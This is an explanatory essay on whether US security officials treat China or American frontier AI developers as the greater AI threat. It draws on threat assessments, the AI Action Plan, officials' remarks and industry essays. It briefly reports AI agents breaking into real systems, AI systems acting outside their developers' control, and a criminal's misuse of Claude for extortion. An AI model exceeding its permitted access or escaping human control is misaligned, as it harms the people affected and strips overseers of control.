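# China and American AI developers as security threats: how the US national security establishment ranks them

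## Two accounts of where the danger from AI lies

Artificial intelligence has been a subject of American national security policy since the late 2010s, and for most of that time officials have treated it as a contest with China. In a second account that has developed alongside this one, the danger comes from the American companies that build the most capable systems. These companies may sell a dangerous system, have it stolen, fail to control it, or decline to supply it. An official can hold both views, but they compete for attention and money and lead to different policies.

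The national security establishment consists of the White House security staff, the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, the offices that run export controls and sanctions, the congressional security committees, and the think tanks and former officials around them. The range of agencies involved has become wide. For example, President Biden sent the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to the National Science Foundation and the White House office for pandemic preparedness, as well as to the secretaries of state and defense and the heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA).

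Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training takes compute, meaning processing power, on a scale that few organisations can pay for. In the memorandum the Biden White House recalled that security institutions had themselves pioneered radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion; the current advances in AI, it conceded, had occurred mostly outside government. Officials therefore deal with this technology largely as customers and petitioners. (Since an executive order of 29 September 2026 the Trump administration's official term for artificial intelligence has been "super intelligence", which in its usage does not mean AI beyond human ability.)

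Their main point of contact with the industry is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025. According to the House Science Committee (2026), he told it to evaluate both American and adversary systems for risks including cyberattack and biological weapons. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* notes that CAISI has no power to issue regulations.

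### Five dangers and where they point

The most familiar danger is that a rival state gains the lead. Analysts express the lead as the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones on a stated measure, so its size depends on the measure they pick. Officials who fear losing the lead usually adopt a race framing, which describes AI as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. The introduction to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan takes this view. It says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reprints the introduction with comments by its researchers in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In this account, China is the only threat, American developers are on the United States' side, and any rule that slows them down is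 a disadvantage.

Misuse is harder to assign to a country, because a terrorist group, criminal gang or foreign intelligence service might use any capable model, whoever trained it, to break into computer networks or help make a biological weapon. American developers attract concern because their models are the most capable, and Chinese developers do because many of their best models are open-weight. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters, and the developer cannot later cut off someone who misuses them. CNAS commentator Caleb Withers wrote in July 2025 that Chinese open-weight models were more capable and more widely used than American open-weight models.

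Theft involves both countries, because most officials have China in mind as the thief and American laboratories hold what would be stolen. The Biden White House listed research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage as methods that foreign competitors had used before. It also asked agencies to guard "critical technical artifacts", items that would make a powerful AI capability much cheaper to recreate or use. Poor security at a company makes spying easier, so the remedy has to address company security as well as spying. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a borderline case of theft because the copier needs only the model's answers, not its files.

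Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it, does not require hostile intent. Any developer could cause it, but the concern falls first on whoever runs the most capable systems, and those have been American companies. In 2024 the Biden White House wanted testers to check whether models could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously or automate the building of other models that could. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* raises the same concern in more technical terms. It says that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that this makes their behaviour hard to predict, and it proposes a research programme on control and interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs. In 2026, American developers' AI agents broke into real systems, which gave officials actual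 incidents to consider.

The remaining danger is that the state depends on power held by a private company. Even a company that does nothing wrong poses this danger if soldiers or analysts rely on its models, because it can change its terms, withdraw or fail. On this account the threat comes from American developers, because American agencies buy from them. Hints of this concern appear in documents that are mostly about other subjects. The Trump White House's AI plan advised the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud providers for priority access to compute in a national emergency, which makes sense only if access might otherwise be in doubt. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS warned in his comments on the plan that a few large companies could come to control access to the whole field. In May, CNAS (2026) asked policymakers to define acceptable levels of concentration among AI companies and to assess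 the security risks of Chinese models on the American market. A month later, the Atlantic Council commission's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026) linked the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model with dangerous cyber capabilities, to the need for a new kind of partnership between government and industry.

### Why security institutions look abroad first

Four of these five dangers involve American companies, yet the establishment usually starts with China, partly because of what its agencies are meant to do. When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it denied the agency police powers and internal security functions. The NSA collects foreign communications, and standing rules restrict what either agency may gather on Americans, including American companies. The FBI does work at home, but its counterintelligence officers look for the agents of foreign powers. A CIA analyst could write a paper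 on the Chinese developer DeepSeek as part of her normal work, but she would have to justify writing the same paper on OpenAI. Agencies with these mandates produce the annual threat assessment, most recently in 2026.

Even the Biden White House, which wanted the agencies to think about American laboratories, framed the question in terms of foreign threats. Biden's memorandum gave the National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities in order to better identify foreign threats to the American AI industry. Testers at the Commerce Department and elsewhere were responsible for examining what the industry itself might do.

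The standard method of rating threats also leads analysts to rank China above American developers. They rate a threat by roughly multiplying estimates of an actor's capability and intent, so if either is zero, there is no threat. China has both. A frontier developer has great capability but no evident wish to harm the United States, so its rating is near zero. An AI system that escapes its controls has no intent of the kind the method measures, and a supplier's refusal to sell is not an attack, so neither raises the rating. Safety engineers instead multiply the probability of a failure by the harm it would do, and by that measure the same company might rank high.

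The government's security tools are also designed mainly for foreign threats. Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to listed countries, companies or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department writes and enforces them, and the controls on AI chips are the best known. They bind American sellers, but their purpose is to keep the listed items from foreign buyers. The main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, applies to threats whose source is wholly or largely outside the United States. Even the supply-chain-risk designation, a government finding that a vendor's product could endanger federal systems and which limits its use in government contracts, grew out of fears of sabotage by an adversary. Against a domestic company, the government mostly has contract terms, voluntary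 testing and ordinary law such as antitrust, and security officials control little of that.

Much of this explanation is inferred from how the offices work, and there is little direct testimony to support it. Chilukuri, in another comment for CNAS, observed that the intelligence community typically looks abroad while the Commerce Department looks at home, and that the two analyses are rarely combined. He was complaining that Washington has no standing capacity to compare American technology with that of its competitors, which is narrower than a theory of how officials rank threats. Even a complete institutional explanation would not prove the ranking wrong. Scholars of securitisation study how officials turn an issue into a security matter by naming it as one, but an issue treated this way can still be dangerous. An organisation built to watch foreign rivals will sometimes be watching the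 right thing, and Beijing's conduct from 2017 gave it many reasons to watch China.

### The China account in four documents, 2017 to 2025

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council released a national plan for AI, available in English as DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The target for the size of its core AI industry was 150 billion yuan in 2020 and more than 1 trillion in 2030. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and ordered closer integration of civilian and military research, so that AI could support command decisions and defence equipment.

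Those passages are alarming to a defence planner, but much of the rest of the plan concerns farms, hospitals, courts and care for the elderly. In it, the State Council also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) added in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, and that the bureaucracy was now "lurching into motion" behind them. The plan is therefore weaker evidence of a state-run campaign than its target dates suggest.

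The document that set the 2030 goal also made demands on Chinese developers, which American discussion of the goal tends to leave out. Companies were to choose the technical route and take the lead in setting product standards. In return, the State Council wanted to supervise the whole process from the design of an algorithm to its use, hold designers accountable, and have a system of security assessment in place by 2025. These were aspirations and not yet law.

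Congress had meanwhile set up its own inquiry, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Its 15 members included technologists, business executives and security professionals, according to the preface of its *Final Report* (2021). Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was his deputy. Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google were also members. Leading members of the armed services and intelligence committees had nominated several commissioners, including Schmidt, Work and Catz, according to the NSCAI membership list.

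The commissioners' central claim about China, quoted in ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*, was that it had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if current trends did not change. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work described China as already a peer in many areas. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* called on the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". But the commissioners opposed a general break with China in research and trade and proposed "targeted disentanglement" instead, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*. They also opened the executive summary by denying that the race for AI was like the space race to the moon.

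The commission asked comparatively little of developers. Schmidt and Work wanted government to work with the private sector on standards that protect privacy, but the commission wrote its detailed blueprints for departments and agencies, and it proposed $40 billion of federal money for research. It did see one danger inside the industry. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* highlighted its warning that consolidation among AI companies threatened American competitiveness. The commission thus treated the power of large companies as a problem chiefly because it might help China win. It is unsurprising that a panel with this membership asked more of government than of business. That does not discredit its reading of China, but large technology companies did help shape the China account early on.

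Biden's memorandum of October 2024 was the first of the American documents to cover the second account at any length. An executive order from the previous year had required it, and it ran to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. In the opening statement of policy, the White House referred only to "strategic competitors", without naming any. It described them as having made AI a top strategic priority and said they might soon outspend American developers, which fits China, with its 2017 plan, better than anyone else.

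The AI Safety Institute had 180 days, "subject to private sector cooperation", to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover offensive cyber operations, biological and chemical weapons, and autonomous malicious behaviour. The NSA had 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of models' cyber skills, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. If testers found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer and pass on any recommendations. Developers could expect easier visas for skilled staff and help against foreign spies.

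Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. He had already rescinded the executive order that led to the memorandum, and the plan's first heading promises the removal of "red tape and onerous regulation". The plan revives the comparison that the commission had rejected, saying that America must win the AI race as it won the space race. It also names China openly. It calls on CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, on diplomats to resist Chinese influence in international bodies, and on Commerce to explore location checks on advanced chips and draft new controls on components of chip-making machines.

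The White House's *AI Action Plan* demanded little of developers. Federal buyers were to contract only with companies whose language models were free of "top-down ideological bias", and agencies were to help laboratories guard against hackers and disloyal insiders. The plan kept testing for dangerous capabilities, "in partnership with" the developers. Its official page lists this testing sixth of seven measures under international diplomacy and security, below four on exports and technology controls and one on Chinese influence. The testing mainly concerns American products, but the plan justifies including it there on the grounds that, because America leads, the risks in its frontier models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". On that reasoning, an American model that can break into a power grid is worth studying because a Chinese one will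 follow. That is a good argument for testing American models, but it doesn't settle what the government should do if the American one is already dangerous.

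## How US officials rank the threats in documents and speeches

The AI Action Plan is a policy statement and did not have to include proof that China is the greater danger. Intelligence analysts work under stricter rules, which require them to say what they believe and how likely it is, using terms with fixed meanings ("almost certainly" means 95 to 99 per cent). A politician who calls something the biggest risk is also judging how much each kind of harm matters, and usually has a policy in mind. The analysts describe China as a formidable rival in AI, but the claim that its progress is the worst danger AI poses comes from the politicians.

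### The threat assessment of March 2026

The U.S. intelligence agencies publish an unclassified account of threats every year. The 2026 *Annual Threat Assessment* (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) gives AI a little over a page, after drugs, migration, terrorism, missiles and the Arctic. The agencies begin with the technology itself and write early on that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". They discuss China at the end of the passage, calling it "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and writing that it aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. They attribute China's rapid adoption of AI to a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and foreign partnerships.

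Neither statement about China ranks it against the other dangers of AI. A "competitor" here means a competitor of the United States, so no American company could be on the list. The sentence about 2030 describes an aim, and the analysts don't estimate how likely China is to achieve it. China's State Council made part of that aim public in 2017, when it set its 2030 goal. The analysts infer from the goal that Beijing means to displace the United States. This is a reasonable inference, but a policymaker can't learn from it how close China is.

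The remark about human control is harder to classify because it uses the word "essential" rather than a probability, and the analysts cite no incident. Their closest thing to an explanation is a passage on military and intelligence uses of AI, such as choosing targets, designing weapons and running uncrewed vehicles. They write that these uses need careful engineering to reduce the risk of AI autonomy before anyone deploys the systems widely. Most of this concerns how governments, including the American one, use AI. The wording is broad enough to cover a model that escapes from its developer, but nothing suggests that the analysts had one in mind.

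The assessment names no American AI developer, either as a source of risk or as a target. Its scope cannot fully explain the omission. Congress asks for a report on worldwide threats, and the analysts concentrate on the most direct and serious ones over the next year, but they also cover dangers other than hostile acts by foreigners abroad. They judge that the most likely terrorist attack in the United States would come from a lone offender based there, and in a passage on state weapons programmes they warn that advances in biotechnology could lead to the accidental release of pathogens. Both passages have a foreign link, in propaganda or in foreign laboratories, but so would a theft by foreign spies from an American AI company.

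The analysts used information available up to 14 March, before the spring alarm over Anthropic's Mythos and before the public learned that American developers' agents had broken into real systems. They wrote for the public, and according to the foreword, policymakers can get more information in a classified setting. The omission therefore shows that the agencies were not publicly presenting any American developer as a threat in mid-March. They published no comparison of the companies with China, so the omission does not show that they judged the companies less dangerous.

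Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate on 18 March. Her written statement (Gabbard, 2026) is more pointed about human control than the assessment is. It refers to "the machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She discussed China in the next paragraph but did not say which worried her more. She added that large-scale use of AI poses risks "even if China does completely overtake the U.S." The sentence would make more sense with "does not", but on either reading the risk does not depend on which country leads.

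A day later, in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, Gabbard (2026) told the House intelligence committee that she was giving the agencies' assessments, not her own views. This time she left out the words about China overtaking and called the risks "serious". She introduced the finding on China with "the IC assesses", meaning the intelligence community, but not the sentence about human control of machines. That may mean her office regarded human control as advice rather than a finding, but the evidence is weak because she used the phrase unevenly throughout the speech.

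In both her written Senate statement and her House remarks, Gabbard gave one example of AI in a cyberattack. She said that in August 2025 "cyber actors" had used an AI tool to extort governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. She did not name the attackers or the tool. The details closely match a case that Anthropic made public that month, in which a criminal had used its model Claude. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called the operation "China-run", but that label appears in neither of Gabbard's texts.

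### What changed from the 2025 edition

The *ATA 2025 Unclassified Report* (2025), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, was blunter about China than the 2026 report. It stated that China "almost certainly has a multifaceted, national-level strategy" to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. In the 2026 report, China only "aims" to do this, with no "almost certainly" and no mention of a strategy.

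In the 2025 edition, the analysts also listed theft, cyber operations and sanctions evasion among the ways China was speeding up its technological progress, along with lawful investment and research partnerships. They wrote that China had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from companies in Asia, Europe and North America, and that Chinese entities were involved in as much as 80 per cent of American economic espionage cases as of 2021. They thought the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and support attack networks. The AI pages of the 2026 edition don't include any of these points.

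Both editions call China the most active and persistent cyber threat to government, private-sector and critical infrastructure networks. The 2025 edition cites Volt Typhoon, in which Chinese hackers gained access to critical infrastructure so that they could attack it in a crisis, and Salt Typhoon, in which they compromised American telecommunications. It adds that if Beijing expected a major conflict, it might consider attacking infrastructure and military assets to slow American decisions, cause panic and obstruct the movement of forces.

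In the 2026 edition, the analysts omit both names and attribute the preparation for attacks to Russia as well as China. They also expect less damage than in the earlier edition, judging that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable" disruption to American transport. These judgements are firmer than anything in either edition about the 2030 goal, because they rest on intrusions that have happened. They are good reasons to watch China closely, but they are not findings about AI. The analysts do not suggest in either cyber section that the hackers needed advanced models, or that a longer American lead in AI would have kept them out.

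Some specialists found the 2026 edition too mild. In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Montgomery and Yang (2026) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, praised its general analysis of cyber threats but complained that it hedges on specific operations now under way. Defense One noted that AI in election interference and propaganda, which senior intelligence officials had spoken about at length in 2024, had almost disappeared as a subject in 2026. In between, the Trump administration had closed or cut back programmes against misinformation. That sequence suggests caution about treating the published text as a complete record of what the analysts think, though it does not prove that anyone pressured them. The same caution applies to the milder language on China, which appeared while Washington and Beijing were trying to keep a trade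 truce.

### The place of the two strategies

The order of subjects in the assessment is a political choice. Gabbard told both committees that the agencies had followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, starting with the homeland. That strategy sets out the president's goals, and the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy applies them to the armed forces. Both contain claims about adversaries, but neither is an intelligence product. The assessment's list of "top concerns" for the homeland begins with organised crime and drugs and does not include AI. Since the White House set the order, that omission is poor evidence that analysts consider AI a minor danger.

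The analysts took some of their reasoning, as well as their ranking of the threats, from the White House. In the foreword they cite the National Security Strategy for the view that America has exceptional resources and advantages, which they say make some threats to the homeland less acute. They also advise against treating every problem in the world as a direct threat to the United States. Montgomery and Yang, who think the government underestimates its adversaries, judged the assessment "sharper and more strategically sound" than the intelligence analysis in either strategy. If they are right, the strategies are a poor source of evidence for the claims politicians later made about China.

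### Bessent's ranking

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, made the plainest of those claims at the Economic Club of New York on 23 June 2026. "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," he said, according to Seth (2026) in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. The article adds that he thought this outweighed concerns over safety or job losses, but that comparison is the reporter's paraphrase, and the article doesn't quote Bessent on either subject. His prepared text, published by the Treasury as *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent at The Economic Club*, doesn't rank AI risks and mentions AI only as one of several industries in which America must lead. The remark was evidently unscripted, so its exact wording may not reflect settled policy.

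Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, quoted Bessent at the same event as trying to "optimize a very difficult calculus, in terms of innovation and safety" so that America could keep its lead. He treated safety as something to balance against innovation in order to keep that lead, which ranks safety below the lead but does not dismiss it. There is no comparable quotation about jobs, so the claim that he ranked them lower rests only on the paraphrase.

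The official with the clearest public ranking also spent months that spring on a danger from an American product, Mythos. Banks had warned that advanced models might expose critical systems, including the Federal Reserve's payment network, and Mueller's sources said that this had drawn him further into AI policy. In April he met the Fed chair and the heads of the largest banks to discuss Mythos, and he later helped shape an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of advanced models. He could consistently believe that a Chinese lead would be the worst outcome and that Mythos was the more urgent problem. He did not say whether "biggest" meant most serious, most likely or most urgent.

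Bessent has sometimes described the danger as wider than China. Speaking about the April meeting, he asked Fox News viewers to imagine that "China or some non-state actor were ahead of us", according to Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime*. But on 8 September he told a Breitbart News event, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He said that if China pulled away, nothing else would matter, including the large American defence budget. He concluded, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

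An analyst who claimed that nothing else would matter would have to explain what a Chinese lead would let Beijing do, how large the lead would have to be and how likely it was. Bessent explained none of this in the reported remarks, and neither threat assessment includes such an estimate in its AI pages. Bloomberg's reporter thought Bessent was addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes, and his warning is useful in that argument whether or not it is a good forecast.

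He did treat American developers as a problem when he testified to the House Financial Services Committee later in the year. Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he said large laboratories must not achieve "regulatory capture", meaning that they must not shape the rules to suit themselves, because this would stop innovation. The 2021 commission objected to consolidation for much the same reason.

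### Trump, Clayton and Congress

President Trump posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" on 21 September and singled out China as the main obstacle, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). He then rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" the technology at the United Nations. On 29 September he said that he did not want to work with Chinese leader Xi Jinping on governing AI, Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reported. Two weeks earlier, however, Bessent had said that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" with Beijing. Trump resists stricter rules on the grounds that they could help Chinese competitors. He has not said what winning would mean, so his claim is hard to test.

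Jay Clayton's position is more awkward because he runs the intelligence community and also speaks for the president's AI policy. He became director of national intelligence on 3 August, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so the March assessment is not his. In October Trump put him in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its first duty is to ensure that America continues to lead, according to the post reproduced in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal. In the reported remarks he cited no analysis and did not say what the risk consists of, though the statement sounds like an intelligence assessment because he heads American intelligence.

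He has also singled out China less than Bessent or Trump has. In a CNBC interview on 16 October, he said the Chinese, the Russians, the Iranians and the North Koreans all had "significant technical capability" (Frudd 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). His agencies list the same four states as cyber threats, though the AI pages of the March assessment name only China as a competitor. Clayton seems to fear losing first place to anyone hostile, and much of his concern is about attacks on American networks. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* quotes him calling AI both an opportunity and a threat.

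Clayton also treated a criminal case that week as part of the race. Prosecutors had accused a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI of hiding a recording device in one of the company's offices, where staff often held confidential meetings. Clayton said in a press release that the case showed why winning the global race was a "national security prerogative". The accusation is unproven, and the engineer is not Chinese. If it is true, the more immediate problem is security inside an American company, which would need fixing whichever country was ahead.

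Senator Jim Banks and Representative Brian Mast, both Republicans, rank China first with few qualifications. At the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, in June, Banks called China America's "biggest adversary" and Mast called it a "supervillain", according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article republished by Banks's office. Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that a country that gets a model able to find software flaws six days before its rival can use that time to repair its own systems, but that if the rival gets one first, it can use the time to attack.

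Mast's argument for staying ahead of China is better than an appeal to winning because it explains why even a small lead might matter. But it assumes that hospitals and power companies can install repairs within six days, and many could not. It also assumes that the American developer keeps its model out of the wrong hands in the meantime, so the argument depends on how well American companies guard their products.

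### Officials who do not rank, and a case for the opposite order

Gabbard and the March analysts listed concerns about human control and Chinese competition together without saying which was worse. They gave no reason, but one may be that, as Defense One observed, they treat AI less as a separate threat than as something that affects all the others, including hostile states, terrorists and criminals. Analysts who see AI this way have no obvious reason to compare the threat from China's AI with the threat from the behaviour of American models. The comparison is harder to avoid when dividing a budget or deciding whether to delay a model.

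After some researchers warned in the autumn that AI could kill people on a vast scale, legislators from both parties reacted with alarm and called for more action, Cybernews reported. This does not show whether they see China or American AI developers as the greater threat, because legislators can want action on safety and still fear China more. The statements of a few senior politicians also do not show what career officials think, since those officials seldom contradict the president in public.

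In the Conversation article, a scholar of international relations reverses the order, arguing that an unregulated American industry is a greater security threat to the United States than a surge in Chinese capabilities. Hostile foreign actors already use American models for hacking, surveillance and weapons work, and some AI systems have acted outside their developers' control. The scholar also argues that regulation would not hand China the lead, because Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models and a slower American industry would slow them too.

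Bessent's objection to a pause would have some force if Chinese developers could keep up their pace without American models, because the United States would then lose part of its lead by holding back. If they could not, the threat he ranks first would depend partly on how fast American companies chose to go.

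## Silicon Valley's argument that China must not win

Three years before Bessent said in June 2026 that the biggest risk was China getting ahead, Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on the website of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the Silicon Valley venture capital firm he co-founded. He wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. Within weeks he said that the subject was useful in Washington, where mentioning China changed the whole conversation, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*.

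Investors, chip makers and heads of AI companies have since used much the same argument to ask the government for incompatible things. It runs like this:

1. AI will largely decide which states hold military and economic power.
2. China is close enough behind the United States to overtake it.
3. A Chinese lead would be dangerous and hard to reverse.
4. Therefore the United States must keep ahead.

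Anyone who wants to get from "China must not win" to a policy on regulation, chip sales or the armed forces has to add a belief about what keeps a country ahead and what is worth giving up to stay there. Most of the disagreement is about this added belief.

### The premises

The most detailed defence of the first premise is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the long essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. He compared the effect of superintelligence, by which he meant AI far better than people at almost all mental work, to the Gulf War of 1991. In that war, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expected billions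 of automated scientists to produce a century's worth of military inventions in under ten years. He argued that a lead of one to three years in AI would then give as large an advantage as the coalition's lead, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself fast enough.

The Gulf War shows what a generation's lead in weapons can achieve. Whether a year's lead in AI would produce such weapons depends on how quickly armed forces can build and absorb what the automated scientists invent. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who has studied how earlier general-purpose technologies spread, wrote in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He conceded that AI might be different if it sped up its own development. But he pointed out that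 when three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, they spent their Fridays for a time cleaning up the AI's code.

Ding was replying to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in which the company claimed that a government could put a new military AI capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Anthropic has some evidence for this in hacking. It reported that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to its model Mythos, fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Software can reach its users within days, whereas a new weapon has to be manufactured and troops trained to use it. The claim is therefore better supported for cyber operations than for military power as a whole.

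The claim that China is close behind is easier to check. In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated the best Chinese models no higher than those of second-tier American laboratories, but he thought China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI told a conference that before the company released its first reasoning model, it told senior officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind, The Washington Times (2025) reported. In May 2026 a Commerce Department analysis put a newer DeepSeek model about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. These figures support the claim that China is close, but they are a problem for policies that depend on a lasting American lead.

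On the third premise, the writers mostly agree about the Chinese government. Andreessen believed that Beijing saw AI purely as a means of controlling its population and intended to spread that model abroad along with its phone networks, loans and apps. Aschenbrenner feared a permanent dictatorship, because robot soldiers that obey one leader would never join a revolt. Anthropic observed that repression has always needed human enforcers, and cited the facial recognition and biometric surveillance that Chinese security agencies use in Xinjiang. Xinjiang is good evidence of what Beijing would do at home with better tools, but weaker evidence that a Chinese lead would spread authoritarianism abroad. Ding, quoting two scholars of internet governance, likened this fear to the earlier American hope that the internet would make other countries democratic.

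The claim that a lead would be hard to reverse is that a developer with better AI can use it for AI research, and one with more compute can run more experiments, so whoever is ahead should pull further ahead. By that reasoning, OpenAI should have pulled away from DeepSeek, but DeepSeek stayed close. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have kept up by using smuggled or remotely rented American chips and by distillation. If that is right, the United States can make its lead last by stopping these practices. If Chinese engineers would have caught up anyway, neither country can expect to keep a lead for long.

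### Light rules, guarded laboratories or wider sales

Andreessen concluded that the government should mostly leave AI developers alone. He dismissed the fears that AI would kill everyone, ruin society, end employment or make inequality much worse. He accepted that criminals and hostile states would misuse it, but thought the right response was to enforce existing criminal law and use AI for defense. He objected to controls mainly on practical grounds, arguing that AI, unlike plutonium, is "math and code" and that only a totalitarian government could contain it. But if that is true, the United States cannot keep AI from China either, and can lead only by developing it faster.

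David Sacks, another venture capitalist, held a similar view when he became Trump's adviser on AI in 2025. He and two other officials signed the introduction to the AI Action Plan, and he has campaigned against state AI laws, which he says burden start-ups. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that would suit it.

The case for light regulation also depends on rules slowing developers enough to affect the contest with China. Scott Alexander disputed this in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, calling the effect of safety measures "so small that even the sign is uncertain". His claim covers only measures against long-term dangers such as hostile superintelligence, not rules on bias or copyright, which might have a larger effect.

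Aschenbrenner started from the same fear of China but wanted far more government involvement. In Situational Awareness he argued for a lead of about two years, so that the United States could perhaps pause for six months at the most dangerous stage to make sure that people could control the systems. He thought nobody would dare to pause with a lead of only two months. He saw the most urgent weakness inside American companies, where he believed security was so poor that China could easily steal their work. He therefore wanted the laboratories locked down and the largest computing clusters built in the United States, "not in dictatorships that offer easy money". Under his plan, once American victory was certain, Washington would offer Beijing a deal in which it promised not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread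 of dangerous systems.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for a similar position in several essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI and use it to bargain. In a January 2025 essay he warned that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China might pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. Ding quoted the essay and replied that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at only half the American rate, and that China combines civilian and military resources less efficiently than the United States does. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) Amodei listed those who might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first but also included AI companies, which he admitted was awkward for him to say.

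Anthropic's May paper set out a programme based on this position. The company wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and thought this possible if Washington tightened chip controls and acted against distillation. It cited an estimate that the Chinese chip maker Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It preferred not to call the contest a "race", because the word suggests that one side can win for good. Anthropic also supported talks with Chinese experts on safety, and expected them to go best if America had a large lead. Ding doubted that a large lead makes AI safer, and warned that tighter chip controls would damage the cooperation Anthropic said it wanted. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down. This fits Aschenbrenner's reasoning better than Andreessen's, since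 Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly to make slowing down possible.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, agrees that China is close and that leadership matters, but he measures leadership by whose chips the world's developers build on. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taipei that export controls on chips had failed because they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own. He would rather keep foreign developers dependent on American technology by selling widely, including in China. Sacks has made a similar case for selling China some of Nvidia's less advanced chips, so that Huawei does not have the market to itself.

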